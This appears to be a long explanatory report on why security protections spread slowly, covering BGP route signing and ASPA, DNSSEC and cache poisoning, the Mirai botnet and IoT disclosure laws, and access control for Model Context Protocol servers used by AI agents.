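Between 10 June and 7 July 2026, two networks falsely announced 13 small address blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, usually for a few minutes at a time. None of the blocks had an origin record at the time, according to BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026). Under today's records, 12 of the 13 announcements would be invalid, but one still would not. CNNIC had begun its mass signing before these attacks, so the attacks cannot have prompted it.

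From 19 July, the attackers left the true origin in place and inserted one of their own networks into the path above it. On 1 August, this affected 1,294 of China Mobile's routes. Origin checking could not detect the change, and BGPKIT missed it at first because it had searched only for false origins. The false paths disappeared after 14 October. The attackers may have changed their method because of the new records, but the routing data do not show why they changed it.

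ASPA is meant to protect against such cases, since a carrier's signed list of providers would have shown that the inserted network was not one of them. The number of networks with a list rose from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, or about 0.5% of all networks (APNIC, 2026). *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports 4,136 on 16 November 2026, or nearly 5%. The rise followed the registries' addition of ASPA to their own systems, at RIPE NCC in 2025 and at ARIN by January 2026.

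Which networks publish a provider list matters more than how many do. Large carriers such as Cogent, Arelion and AT&T have signed statements that they have no provider, which helps expose any path that shows them as another network's customer. Zhang found that, of the 70 networks with such a statement, 53 appeared on no path in the routing data, while each of the seven large carrier networks that did appear was on paths to about 80% of all address blocks. Nine of the 15 networks that others most often list as providers, including Hurricane Electric and Lumen, had published neither a list nor a statement.

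Enforcement is at an earlier stage. The Internet exchange YYCIX was the first to check routes with ASPA, in 2023. In June 2026, ASPA checking worked in a few open-source routing programs, and Cisco was still testing it in one of its router systems. The IETF's checking procedure was still a draft in November.

The IETF published BGPsec in 2017. Nine years later, an analysis quoted by Ipregistry described it as "essentially undeployed". SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* predicts that BGPsec will have to wait for the next generation of routing systems.

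### A protection that mainly helps others

The addresses on packets have a similar weakness. A computer can give another computer's address as the sender's, as in the attack Morris described in 1985. Attackers use this to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests to many servers with the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

The simple remedy is for a network to check the packets leaving it and drop any with a sender address that does not belong there. This works best near the source, where the operator knows which addresses its customers hold, because networks further along cannot tell a false address from a real one.

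A network that installs the filter recommended in the IETF's BCP 38 protects other networks' customers. It has to do the work and risks dropping legitimate traffic, while its own exposure to floods depends on whether other networks filter. In Ozment and Schechter's model, the adopter's own benefit is close to zero, so adoption by others never makes the filter worthwhile. Huston wrote in 2019 that operators ignored BCP 38 about as much as they had twenty years before, despite a continuous stream of attacks. Origin records had an easier start because a holder who signs them protects its own addresses.

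### Case record

These entries describe origin records, except where they mention rejection.

- *Capability shipped*: the late 1980s.
- *Protection specified*: about 2000 for S-BGP. The IETF published the RPKI standards in 2012.
- *Protection usable*: 2011, when the registries began to issue certificates.
- *Half adopted*: 2024, as the share of IPv4 routes with a valid record (switched on). Rejection has not reached half on APNIC's worldwide measure.
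- *Latest share*: 70.3% of routes had a valid record in September 2026. Support for rejecting invalid routes was 26.6% in February 2026.
- *What moved it*: large carriers that rejected invalid routes, after small networks had tried it first, and in 2026 the mass signing by China's national registry. Better registry tools probably helped.

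## Signed answers in the domain name system

Before a computer can send data to a website, it must turn a name such as wikipedia.org into a numerical address. The domain name system (DNS) supplies that address, but its original design gave computers no way to tell a true answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the answers, first became a standard in 1997. In 2025 it protected about 7% of domains, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

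### How a forged answer misleads a computer

Administrators of the early Internet exchanged a single file that listed every machine's name and address. This became unworkable as the network grew, and in 1983 engineers designed the domain name system (DNS), a database spread over many servers.

Suppose Ana types bank.example into her browser. Her computer sends a query for the site's IP address to a *resolver*, a server that her Internet provider usually runs. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .example. These refer it to the bank's servers, which return the address. The resolver passes the address to Ana's computer and keeps a copy in its cache so that it can answer the next customer faster.

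A criminal can try to reply to the resolver before the bank does. If the resolver accepts the forgery, it sends every customer who asks for bank.example to the criminal's machine until the stored copy expires. This attack is called *cache poisoning*. According to the Internet Society's *DNSSEC History Project*, researchers at Berkeley knew of it in 1989. Bellovin described the attack in a 1993 paper but held the paper back so that criminals could not use it. Early in 1995 he found a copy in a convicted computer criminal's public files and published the paper that year. Signatures were a fairly obvious remedy, but they were delayed by larger messages, the difficulty of changing the DNS, and the same obstacles that had kept cryptography out of other early protocols.

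### A chain of signatures

With DNSSEC, the bank signs its DNS records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. A criminal could publish a key too, so someone must vouch for the bank's. The bank sends a short fingerprint of its key to the operator of .example, which signs it, and the operator of the root does the same for .example's key. The resolver needs to know only the root's public key in advance:

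1. The root's signature confirms the fingerprint of .example's key.
2. The signature of .example confirms the fingerprint of the bank's key.
3. The bank's signature confirms the address.

If a signature is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. If .example holds no fingerprint for the bank, the resolver treats the bank's domain as unsigned and accepts answers without checking them. A bank therefore gains almost nothing from signing its records if it never delivers the fingerprint to .example.

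Domain operators sign records and resolver operators check the signatures, so either can happen without the other. In Ghana, about 99% of measured users can have signatures checked, but the country's own domain, .gh, is unsigned (CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*). Pakistan's .pk is now signed, but an October 2026 scan of 158,561 domains under it found only one that passed every check. Another 1,230 had signed their records but had no fingerprint in .pk (CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates*).

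Checking at the resolver also leaves gaps. An attacker between Ana and her resolver can still alter an unencrypted answer. When a check fails, the resolver returns only a general server error. Huston notes that in more than a third of cases, the user's computer then queries a different resolver, which may not check at all.

### From the first standard to a signed root

The IETF published the first version of DNSSEC in January 1997. Sweden's registry, which runs .se, wanted to sign its domain in 2000 but found problems with privacy and scale. The early design also required every signed domain to renew its keys whenever the root changed its own keys. The IETF published a redesign in March 2005, and engineers had solved the privacy and scale problems by 2008. Much of the delay in the first decade therefore came from a design that large registries could not use.

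The root, at the top of the chain, also lacked signatures. The US Department of Commerce supervised the root, and whoever held the root's key would have power over its contents, so governments and engineers argued about who should hold the key. The root was not signed until July 2010.

### Kaminsky's attack and the quick patch

A resolver puts a number on each query and accepts only a reply that carries the same number. A forger who cannot see the query has to guess among 65,536 possibilities. A forger who guessed wrong used to have to wait before trying again, because the resolver stored the true answer and did not ask again until that answer expired.

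In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to keep guessing. The attacker makes the resolver look up a stream of invented names, such as 1.bank.example and 2.bank.example. None of them is in the cache, so each triggers a new query and allows another guess. A forged reply with the right number can also give a false address for the bank's DNS servers, which lets the attacker control the resolver's answers for the whole domain. Customers of an Internet provider usually share its resolver, so one success could mislead them all.

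Software makers released patches before the details became public that August. Patched resolvers also varied the port, a second number attached to each query, so the forger had to guess both numbers at once. This multiplied the possible combinations by thousands, making forgery harder but still possible. A resolver's operator could install the patch alone, as an ordinary software update, and it helped protect every domain immediately. DNSSEC, by contrast, needed the root, the registry, the domain's operator and the resolver's operator to act. In Trammell's terms, the patch lowered P, the chance that DNSSEC would stop an attack, without lowering DNSSEC's costs.

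The attack shook the industry's inertia "a bit", according to the Internet Society history. The White House Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to sign their domains, and the root zone was signed afterwards. Others had reasons to wait. The engineer Olaf Kolkman described a standoff like the one over signed email, in which domain owners waited for Internet providers to check signatures and providers waited for owners to sign. One estimate put the cost at €1.2–1.5 million for Poland's registry and the companies that sold its 1.3 million names, or about €1 per name. The benefit was harder to estimate, partly because companies that had suffered cache poisoning were reluctant to admit it.

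### Who signs and who checks

Signing varies enormously between top-level domains. These shares come from the counts in StatDNS's *TLD Zone File Statistics April 2026 Reports* (2026).

| Top-level domain | Domains | Share signed |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 161.1 million | 4.3% |
| .net | 12.2 million | 5.0% |
| .org | 11.7 million | 5.1% |
| .ch (Switzerland) | 2.6 million | 53% |
| .se (Sweden) | 1.4 million | 60% |
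| .ee (Estonia) | 184,000 | 26% |
| .gov (US governments) | 15,519 | 13% |

The .gov figure does not show whether the federal order worked, because most .gov names now belong to state and local governments. A 2018 government list had 1,311 federal domains, so the 2,042 signed names could include all of them or far fewer.

Unlike HTTPS, DNSSEC has a lower share by use than by number of domains. In *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, Huston (2025) used data from Cloudflare's public resolver and found that only 3% of queries were for signed names, less than half the share of domains that are signed. Most very popular names are unsigned.

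Checking is more common than signing. The share of users whose resolvers check signatures was 25% in 2020, according to CircleID's *Technology Adoption in the Internet*, and 36% in 2025. A few companies can quickly raise or lower this figure. When the Dutch carrier KPN turned on checking, it covered 30–40% of the country's Internet users, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*. Huston lists providers in India and Mongolia that had turned checking on, and others in Romania, Portugal and South Africa that had turned it off.

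### What a small discount bought

Most people get a domain from a *registrar*, a company that sells names on behalf of the registries and often runs its customers' DNS servers too. For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (2017), Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought domains from 20 of the most popular registrars and from the ten with the most signed domains. They tried to turn on DNSSEC as a customer would, first with the registrar's servers and then with their own. They also used daily scans of all domains under .com, .net and .org, covering 21 months, and under .nl and .se.

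Only three of the 20 popular registrars could sign domains that they hosted. GoDaddy charged $35 a year for signing, and 0.02% of its domains had working signatures. OVH signed domains for free when customers asked, and 25.9% of its domains had working signatures.

Customers who ran their own servers had to pass the fingerprint to the registrar. Eleven of the 20 registrars accepted one, but only two of those rejected a fingerprint that did not match the domain's key. A mismatched fingerprint makes the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. During a web chat, one support agent installed the researchers' fingerprint on someone else's domain. At Cloudflare, which ran DNS servers but was not the registrar, about 40% of the domains whose owners had turned on DNSSEC had no fingerprint in place.

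The Dutch and Swedish registries gave registrars a discount on the yearly fee for each correctly signed domain, €0.28 for .nl and about $1.10 for .se. The registries tested the domains every day, and registrars with too many faults could lose later discounts. At the end of 2016, 51.6% of .nl domains and 46.7% of .se domains published a signing key, compared with 0.7% of .com domains.

The national figures alone do not prove that the money mattered, because countries differ in many ways and both registries also helped to develop DNSSEC and its software. Comparisons within a single company are better evidence. The Swedish registrar Loopia completed DNSSEC by default for .se domains, where it earned a discount, but not for .com. KPN did so only for .nl, where it also earned a discount. Both companies were able to do it for .com, since they added the fingerprint on request when the researchers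 used their own servers for a .com domain.

Norway's experience suggests that such payments need not be permanent. From the end of 2014, its registry took 10% off the fee for domains that stayed signed for a whole year. It also trained registrars and told them they could sign domains without asking each customer. A large share of the country's domains were signed within months, and according to SIDN, that share held after the last discount in December 2017. Ten registrars held 98.4% of the signed domains, so the scheme had needed to persuade only a few companies.

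A registrar can also sign its customers' domains without a discount. In March 2015 the Dutch company PCExtreme turned on DNSSEC for its .com, .net and .org domains, and the share that were signed rose from 0.44% to 98.3% in ten days. *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption*, a CircleID article on a study of 257 million domains, reports that signing is concentrated among companies that enable it by default.

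### Costs and outages

One explanation for DNSSEC's failure to spread is that it takes a lot of work to maintain and mistakes have severe consequences. Visitors to a website with an expired certificate get a warning that they can often click past, but a domain with a faulty signature cannot be reached by anyone whose resolver checks signatures. When a large US Internet provider first turned on checking, NASA made a mistake with its domain's keys, and the provider's customers could not reach the site just as a NASA event was attracting wide interest. Huston explains that the provider had to either turn checking off or keep a manual list of domains to exempt.

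Operators also have to replace keys. To change a domain's main key, the operator must get a new fingerprint to the registry and keep the old key working until stored copies of the old records expire. In NLnet Labs' *DNSSEC Operations in 2026*, operators of top-level domains most often mentioned their dependence on a few essential people, followed by uncertainty about how to recover from a failure.

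Even organisations with the expertise to use DNSSEC often do not. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires registrars to offer it, but only 9.46% of 698 accredited registrars use it on their own domains, according to CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It*. In a test of 905 domains for CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains used it, compared with 33.8% of government domains outside the United States. The article attributes such gaps to whether an organisation has made the upkeep part of someone's job. The samples were small and hand-picked, but the results fit Huston's view that operators of popular names fear an outage more than an attack.

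### Whether HTTPS made DNSSEC unnecessary

A deferred protection may also fail to arrive because a substitute provides much of the same protection. If a forged DNS answer sends Ana to a criminal's server, that server has no valid certificate for bank.example, and her browser shows a warning. HTTPS therefore stops many of the attacks that DNSSEC would have stopped, which lowers P. Trammell and Huston both give this as a reason for weak demand. Web certificates arrived first and were good enough for most purposes, so site owners had little reason to add a second system.

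The timing complicates the explanation that HTTPS substituted for signed answers, because most page loads did not use HTTPS until 2016, six years after the root zone was signed. However, banks and shops, which had the most to lose from forged answers, used it before then.

HTTPS also cannot explain the differences between countries, since browsers check certificates the same way in Sweden and the United States. HTTPS plausibly left DNSSEC with only a small remaining benefit, too little to make most registrars act. Where a registrar could sign thousands of domains automatically, its cost per domain was also small, and a discount of €0.28 could be enough to persuade it to sign.

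Certificates are an incomplete substitute for DNSSEC, because a certificate authority uses the DNS to check that an applicant controls a domain. A forger who deceives the authority's resolver can therefore obtain a genuine certificate. A message in *DNSSEC deployment incentives*, a 2019 discussion among DNS operators, points out that certificates ultimately depend on the same root. Since March 2026 authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures before issuing a certificate, but this helps only domains that have them. DNSSEC also supports DANE, which enforces encryption between mail servers, where no browser is present to warn anyone.

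### The case for finishing the job

Supporters of DNSSEC argue that these gaps justify completing it and that automation can now remove most of the work. A domain's server publishes the fingerprint of its new key and signs it with the old one. The registry finds the fingerprint, confirms that the domain would still pass every check, and installs it, so nobody has to copy it by hand. The IETF's new guidelines recommend that resolvers keep a changed fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that an operator can quickly undo a mistake.

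Registries in Switzerland, Sweden, the Czech Republic and several other countries already work this way. Registries such as .com's need ICANN's approval first, and .com alone holds 42% of all domains. APNIC compares the plan to what Let's Encrypt did for certificates. But HTTPS had browser makers that could warn users away from sites without it, while no comparable company penalises unsigned domains. Most registries that automated early were in countries where signing was already common, so their high shares of signed domains do not show what automation would do for .com. APNIC acknowledges that better tools have so far brought only slow growth in signing.

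Even Huston, who in 2019 called DNSSEC "a complete and utter failure", was not ready to write it off for good. Replacing keys, the most delicate part of maintaining the system, has become manageable, at least at the root. On 11 October 2026 ICANN began signing with a new root key, which every resolver that checks signatures had to recognise. The change went as planned, though ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

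### Case record

- *Capability shipped*: 1983.
- *Protection specified*: 1997, with a redesign in 2005.
- *Protection usable*: 2010, when the root had signatures, although many registrars did not support DNSSEC for years afterwards.
- *Half adopted*: not reached worldwide, for either signing or checking. In the Netherlands, half of .nl domains published a signing key by the end of 2016.
- *Latest share*: about 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures in 2025 (switched on), and 36% of users had resolvers that checked them (enforcing). In April 2026 the signed share of .com was 4.3%.
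- *What moved it*: discounts from a few national registries and the defaults of hosting companies for signing, and decisions by large Internet providers for checking.

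## Passwords, updates and bug reporting in connected consumer devices

Connected consumer devices, also called the Internet of Things (IoT), include cameras, home routers, door locks, light bulbs and toys. Operators of websites and networks can add protections to a running system, but the owner of a cheap connected camera is often stuck with the ones it had when it left the factory. In 2025, 40.5% of device makers had a public way for outsiders to report security flaws, which is one of the simplest protections a maker can offer.

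### Three missing protections

Many manufacturers used to give every unit of a model the same factory password. Anyone who found it in a manual could log in to every unit whose owner had not changed it. A manufacturer can prevent this by setting a different password for each unit and printing it on the label.

People discover flaws in a device's software after the maker has sold it, and only an update can repair them. If the maker states an update period, buyers know how long it will supply repairs. Of the three protections, updates cost the maker most, because it must keep paying engineers after the income from the sale has stopped.

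Independent researchers find many of these flaws and need a way to report them to the maker. In a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, a maker publishes a contact for such reports and explains how it will handle them. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the maker generally acknowledges a report within a day or two and often releases a fix within 30 to 90 days, and the flaw then becomes public. A researcher who cannot get a flaw fixed must keep quiet and leave the devices exposed, ask an authority for help, or publish the flaw while criminals can still use it.

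### How Mirai used factory passwords

In 2016, malware called Mirai hijacked hundreds of thousands of devices, mostly by trying factory passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed its spread from seven months of Internet traffic, scans of infected devices and more than 1,000 samples of the malware. It worked in four steps:

1. An infected device contacted random Internet addresses until one answered on Telnet, an old protocol for sending commands to a distant computer.
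2. It tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords, chosen at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, it sent the address and the login to the attacker's server. Another program then logged in and installed Mirai.
4. The new device began to look for further victims and waited for orders to attack.

Many of the passwords that the Mirai malware tried were for particular models of camera, video recorder and router. A device that used one of the 62 username and password pairs had about a one in six chance of infection each time Mirai tried to log in, and Mirai kept trying. Restarting the device erased Mirai but did not change the password, so Mirai could infect it again.

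Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in the first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. In September it controlled between 200,000 and 300,000. The number peaked at 600,000 in late November, after someone had published Mirai's source code and rival criminals had made their own versions.

The operators used these devices to flood victims with traffic. On 21 September they sent 623 gigabits per second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. A month later they attacked Dyn, a company that ran domain name servers for other businesses. The attack made it hard to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services such as PlayStation's, which used Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident. They counted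 15,194 attacks in the five months to February 2017.

Unique passwords would have stopped the original Mirai but not all of its successors. The November peak came from a version that exploited a flaw in the system Internet providers use to manage customers' routers. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers lost service, could update its routers automatically and soon fixed them.

The danger of shared passwords was already known. An earlier network, Carna, had used factory passwords to take control of 420,000 devices for a project called the "Internet Census 2012".

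### Who pays for a hijacked device

A camera infected with Mirai still worked. If 200,000 devices had shared the attack on Krebs equally, each would have sent about three megabits per second, roughly as much as one video stream. The owner might have noticed a slow connection but had little reason to suspect the camera.

The victims were usually strangers to both the device's owner and its maker. When Mirai attacked Krebs, 41.5% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets that Antonakakis and colleagues later recorded were in the United States. A company that lost a day's sales could hardly recover the money from hundreds of thousands of camera owners abroad. The maker had already been paid and had no contractual duty to the victim. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an *externality*. Externalities also explain why so few networks filter out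 packets with false sender addresses.

Owners bear part of the risk, because an intruder may watch them through the camera. But a shopper cannot tell whether a camera is secure, so a maker that spends more on security struggles to charge more for it. The preamble to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) gives buyers' lack of information as one reason for the law, along with widespread flaws and inconsistent updates.

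Makers behave differently when their customers are better informed. Panesar and colleagues also follow 48 companies that sell connected equipment to businesses, and 44 of them (92%) have a disclosure policy. The group is small and hand-picked, but business customers can ask about security before they sign a contract, and a large order gives them some influence over how the maker responds.

### Eight years of disclosure policies

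The consultancy Copper Horse has surveyed makers of consumer devices for the IoT Security Foundation every year since 2018. Its researchers look up the best-selling connected products at retailers around the world, list the makers, and search each maker's website for a disclosure policy. The list has grown from 332 makers to 491.

| Year | Makers with a disclosure policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
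| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share fell in 2023 because the researchers greatly expanded the list. New makers also hold the share down in ordinary years. Of the 68 makers added in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of those already on the list.

A UK law has required such a policy since April 2024, but its effect on the series is hard to see. The share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. The list has expanded, which may hide some acceleration, but Panesar and colleagues also conclude there has been none. If the trend continued, every maker would have a policy by about 2040.

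Counting only the policies that include a timetable gives better evidence that the law mattered. The UK requires makers to say when they will acknowledge a report and when they will give updates on it, which many older policies did not do. The share of makers whose policy included a timetable more than doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, to 21%, and reached 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies name the UK law, and some makers put these policies among their legal notices, where a researcher might not think to look.

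Counting makers also gives a tiny brand as much weight as Samsung. For a measure closer to what people buy, the researchers checked the makers of popular devices at individual retailers, counting a maker once for each retailer that stocked it.

| Retailers in | With a policy, 2024 | With a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 73% | 86% |
| Continental Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

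The largest rise was in the United States, which has no federal law of this kind. A maker that writes a policy for British customers usually puts it on a website that everyone can read, so the UK law may have raised the American figure too. Part of the rise may come from a change in method. In 2025 the researchers examined at most 15 makers per retailer, while the year before they had examined 29 at Walmart, presumably including less popular brands. *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?*, a separate survey by Consumer Reports, also found a high share among popular products, with 72% of 75 makers having an easy-to-find contact for security reports.

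Makers without a bug-reporting policy are concentrated among small brands and certain products. In 2025, 87.5% of television makers had a policy, compared with 33% of makers of security products such as cameras, 25% of lighting makers and 20% of makers of health and fitness devices. IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) had singled out the same three groups a year earlier. The researchers found an unbranded vehicle tracker on Walmart's website, so anyone who found a flaw in it would have had nobody to report it to.

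A published policy does not guarantee that anyone will act on a report. HackerOne, which handles reports for makers, publishes how often makers respond within its recommended times. The exercise equipment maker Peloton did so 11% of the time, and the barbecue maker Weber 33%. The appliance brand Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. The survey therefore measures whether a protection is available, and overstates how many makers use it properly.

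### What the laws require

California acted first, with a law that took effect in January 2020. It requires "reasonable" security features. For logins from outside the home network, a device meets this standard if it has a unique factory password or requires the owner to choose a new one. The law does not require manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates or to give a contact for reporting flaws.

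| Law | Applies from | Main duties of makers |
|---|---|---|
| California's device law | January 2020 | Reasonable security features, such as unique passwords |
| UK product security regime | 29 April 2024 | Unique passwords, a stated minimum update period, and a public contact with response times |
| EU radio-equipment rules | 1 August 2025 | Protection of networks, personal data and payments in wireless devices |
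| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 (reporting), 11 December 2027 (most duties) | Security throughout a product's life, including a disclosure policy |

The UK regime covers all three missing protections. It grew out of a voluntary code of 13 guidelines that the government published in 2018. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned just before the law took effect, suggests that many makers still lacked these protections under the voluntary code. Of the 33 makers surveyed, 58% had a public contact for bug reports for all their products, 52% met the password rule and 27% stated an update period.

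Even these figures were probably too high, because some of the 394 makers the researchers approached refused to take part for fear of exposing their own failings. When they looked for public evidence on 70 makers, the researchers found that only about a third met the rule on reporting flaws, close to the 35.6% in Copper Horse's survey that year.

Makers told DSIT that the rules were generally simple to follow, except the one on update periods, because complex supply chains made it hard to promise a period for each product. The law lets makers choose the length of that period, so a company can comply by announcing a short one. Buyers can compare products, but they are not necessarily protected for longer.

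The EU's radio-equipment rules apply to wireless devices. They took effect in Northern Ireland on the same date, according to the UK government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*. The Cyber Resilience Act will replace them in December 2027 and covers nearly all hardware and software with a digital element, except products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. A maker that does not comply risks being fined or having its product removed from the market.

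From September 2026, the Act requires makers to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. From 2027, when the main set of rules takes effect, makers must also have a policy for handling reports from researchers. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft of the technical standard for the policy requirement because it would let makers use an ordinary customer service address, an arrangement they call historically "disastrous" for researchers.

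### Checks and enforcement so far

The UK regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a maker to comply, stop sales or recall a product. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues. OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) explains these powers to businesses.

There is little public sign that OPSS has used them. Its published enforcement actions for April to September 2025 concern glass, plywood, toys and baby products, and those for the following six months concern similar goods. None involves the security of a connected device, although the regulator adds to its lists from time to time and they may be incomplete.

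OPSS may have achieved more in private. *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary of the regulator's annual report, says OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases across all kinds of products that year, mostly through advice, and was expanding its work on connected devices. Another law firm, CMS, describes OPSS's approach to the device law as "proportionate and pragmatic".

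The retailer survey suggests that the advice had not reached everyone. More than a year after the UK law took effect, the researchers could find no disclosure policy for 11 of the 81 makers they counted at British retailers. They found six of the 11 on Amazon UK. DSIT found that 88% of brands sell through online marketplaces, where a regulator may have to pursue a small seller on another continent.

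Inspections in Ireland show that cheap wireless products can fail to meet even basic rules. According to ComReg's *Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025*, customs inspections covered 10,318 products in 2025 and found 63% of them non-compliant. Many lacked the maker's details or the CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Inspectors may well have chosen suspicious shipments, so the rate for all imports could be much lower. They checked markings and documents, but a company that omits its details from a product is unlikely to publish a contact for security reports.

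### The Cyber Trust Mark

The United States chose a voluntary label over a national law. In January 2025 the White House (2025) launched the Cyber Trust Mark, a shield logo for wireless consumer devices that pass a security test. By then the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which owns the scheme, had conditionally approved 11 companies to administer it, with the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator.

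The FCC paused the programme that June because UL Solutions had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China, as Neenan (2026) reports. Another administrator withdrew in August, and UL Solutions followed on 19 December, according to an FCC notice. In April 2026, the FCC named the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit certification body, as the new leader (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). FCC staff were still reviewing the first recommendations for standards and tests, and the public had yet to comment on them, so manufacturers had no final standards to meet fifteen months after the launch.

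A working label could help inform buyers, since looking for a logo is easier than inspecting software. It would do less about the externality, because a buyer who doesn't care whether a camera is used to attack strangers has no reason to pay extra for the logo, and the makers of the worst devices don't have to apply for it. Other countries have tied labels to legal duties. Under an amendment published by vLex, certain Japanese and Singaporean labels can replace the statement of compliance that must accompany a device in the UK.

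### Devices already in use

Laws on new products do not improve devices that people already own, and neither the UK nor Australia requires anyone to replace them. The UK rules apply to any product that a business makes available after the start date, including old warehouse stock, and manufacturers told DSIT that they might have to scrap some of that stock. Australia's similar rules cover only devices manufactured from 4 March 2026.

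The resulting delay depends on how long people keep their devices. Suppose the number in use stays constant, every new device complies, and owners replace the same share of devices each year. A device then lasts five years on average if they replace one in five each year, and ten years if they replace one in ten.

| Average life | Half of devices in use comply after | 90% comply after |
|---|---|---|
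| 5 years | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |
| 10 years | 6.6 years | 21.9 years |

On these assumptions, between 24% and 44% of the devices in British homes in December 2026 date from after the law took effect. In the EU, the share of devices in use that meet the Cyber Resilience Act would reach 50% between early 2031 and mid-2034, and 90% between 2038 and 2049. A growing market would shorten these delays because more of the devices would be new, while makers that ignored the law would lengthen them. Slow replacement also delays the spread of new safety features in cars.

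Devices that comply when new can also lose their protection later. If every maker supplied updates for exactly five years, a third of the devices in use would be too old to receive them, assuming an average device life of five years. With an average life of ten years, the share would be 59%. Antonakakis and colleagues compare such devices to computers that still ran Windows XP after Microsoft had stopped supporting it. A stated update period warns buyers when support will end, but owners can keep using the device after that.

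Internet providers can sometimes reduce infections much faster than device replacement does. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of devices infected with Mirai on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 38,589, or 98.5%. Customers could hardly have replaced so many devices in five months, and Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the provider intervened. A provider can, for instance, block Telnet connections from outside its network, which protects old devices without their owners or makers having to do anything. But much of the benefit again goes to other companies' customers.

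### Case record

These entries describe disclosure policies, the only one of the three protections with a long series of measurements.

- *Capability shipped*: no single year. Hundreds of thousands of connected devices with factory passwords were online by 2012.
- *Protection specified*: 2018, in the UK's voluntary code of practice.
- *Protection usable*: by 2018, when about a tenth of makers already had a policy.
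- *Half adopted*: not reached among makers worldwide. Among makers of popular devices at UK retailers, the share was already 73% in 2024.
- *Latest share*: 40.5% of makers had a policy in 2025 (available), and 28% had one with the timetable that UK law requires.
- *What moved it*: the UK law of 2024 for policies with a timetable. The overall share was already rising at a similar pace before the law, for reasons that the survey does not identify.

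## Access control in the Model Context Protocol for AI agents

The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which servers use to supply AI agents with tools, without requiring those servers to check who is calling. In a May 2026 study, 40.55% of the remote MCP servers that researchers found let anyone use their tools.

### How an assistant uses a calendar

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by sending an email or changing a file. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with a single format, so an agent that supports MCP can use any tool that also supports it.

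Suppose Ana's employer runs an MCP server for the company calendar, and she asks her AI assistant to move a meeting to Friday:

1. The assistant connects to the server, which returns a list of its tools with a description of each, such as "list events" and "change event".
2. The language model reads the descriptions and chooses "list events" to look for a free hour.
3. The assistant sends that request, and the server returns Friday's events.
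4. The model picks a free hour, and the assistant calls "change event" to move the meeting.

If the server does not check who is calling, a stranger who finds its address can do all of this too. The stranger could read the names of the company's clients, delete meetings or send staff false invitations. The stranger doesn't need an AI model, because an ordinary program can send the same requests.

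The risk is much smaller when the server runs on Ana's own computer, because the assistant starts it and outsiders cannot connect to it. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that MCP began as a tool for this local, single-user setup, which helps explain the missing check. But Anthropic already knew that some uses would need one. In the first specification, it advised developers to protect user data with access controls and build authorisation into their applications, and acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this.

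### Access without sharing a password

MCP's maintainers chose OAuth, the standard behind requests such as "Allow this app to see your contacts?" It lets Ana give the assistant limited access to the calendar without telling it her password. A login service, which OAuth calls an authorisation server, handles her consent:

1. The assistant contacts the calendar server, which refuses the request and points to its login service.
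2. The assistant opens the login service's page in Ana's browser. She logs in and sees which program wants access.
3. If she agrees, the login service sends her browser back to an address that the assistant controls, along with a one-time code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for a *token*, a string of characters that proves it has permission.
5. The assistant includes the token in every request, and the calendar server checks it.

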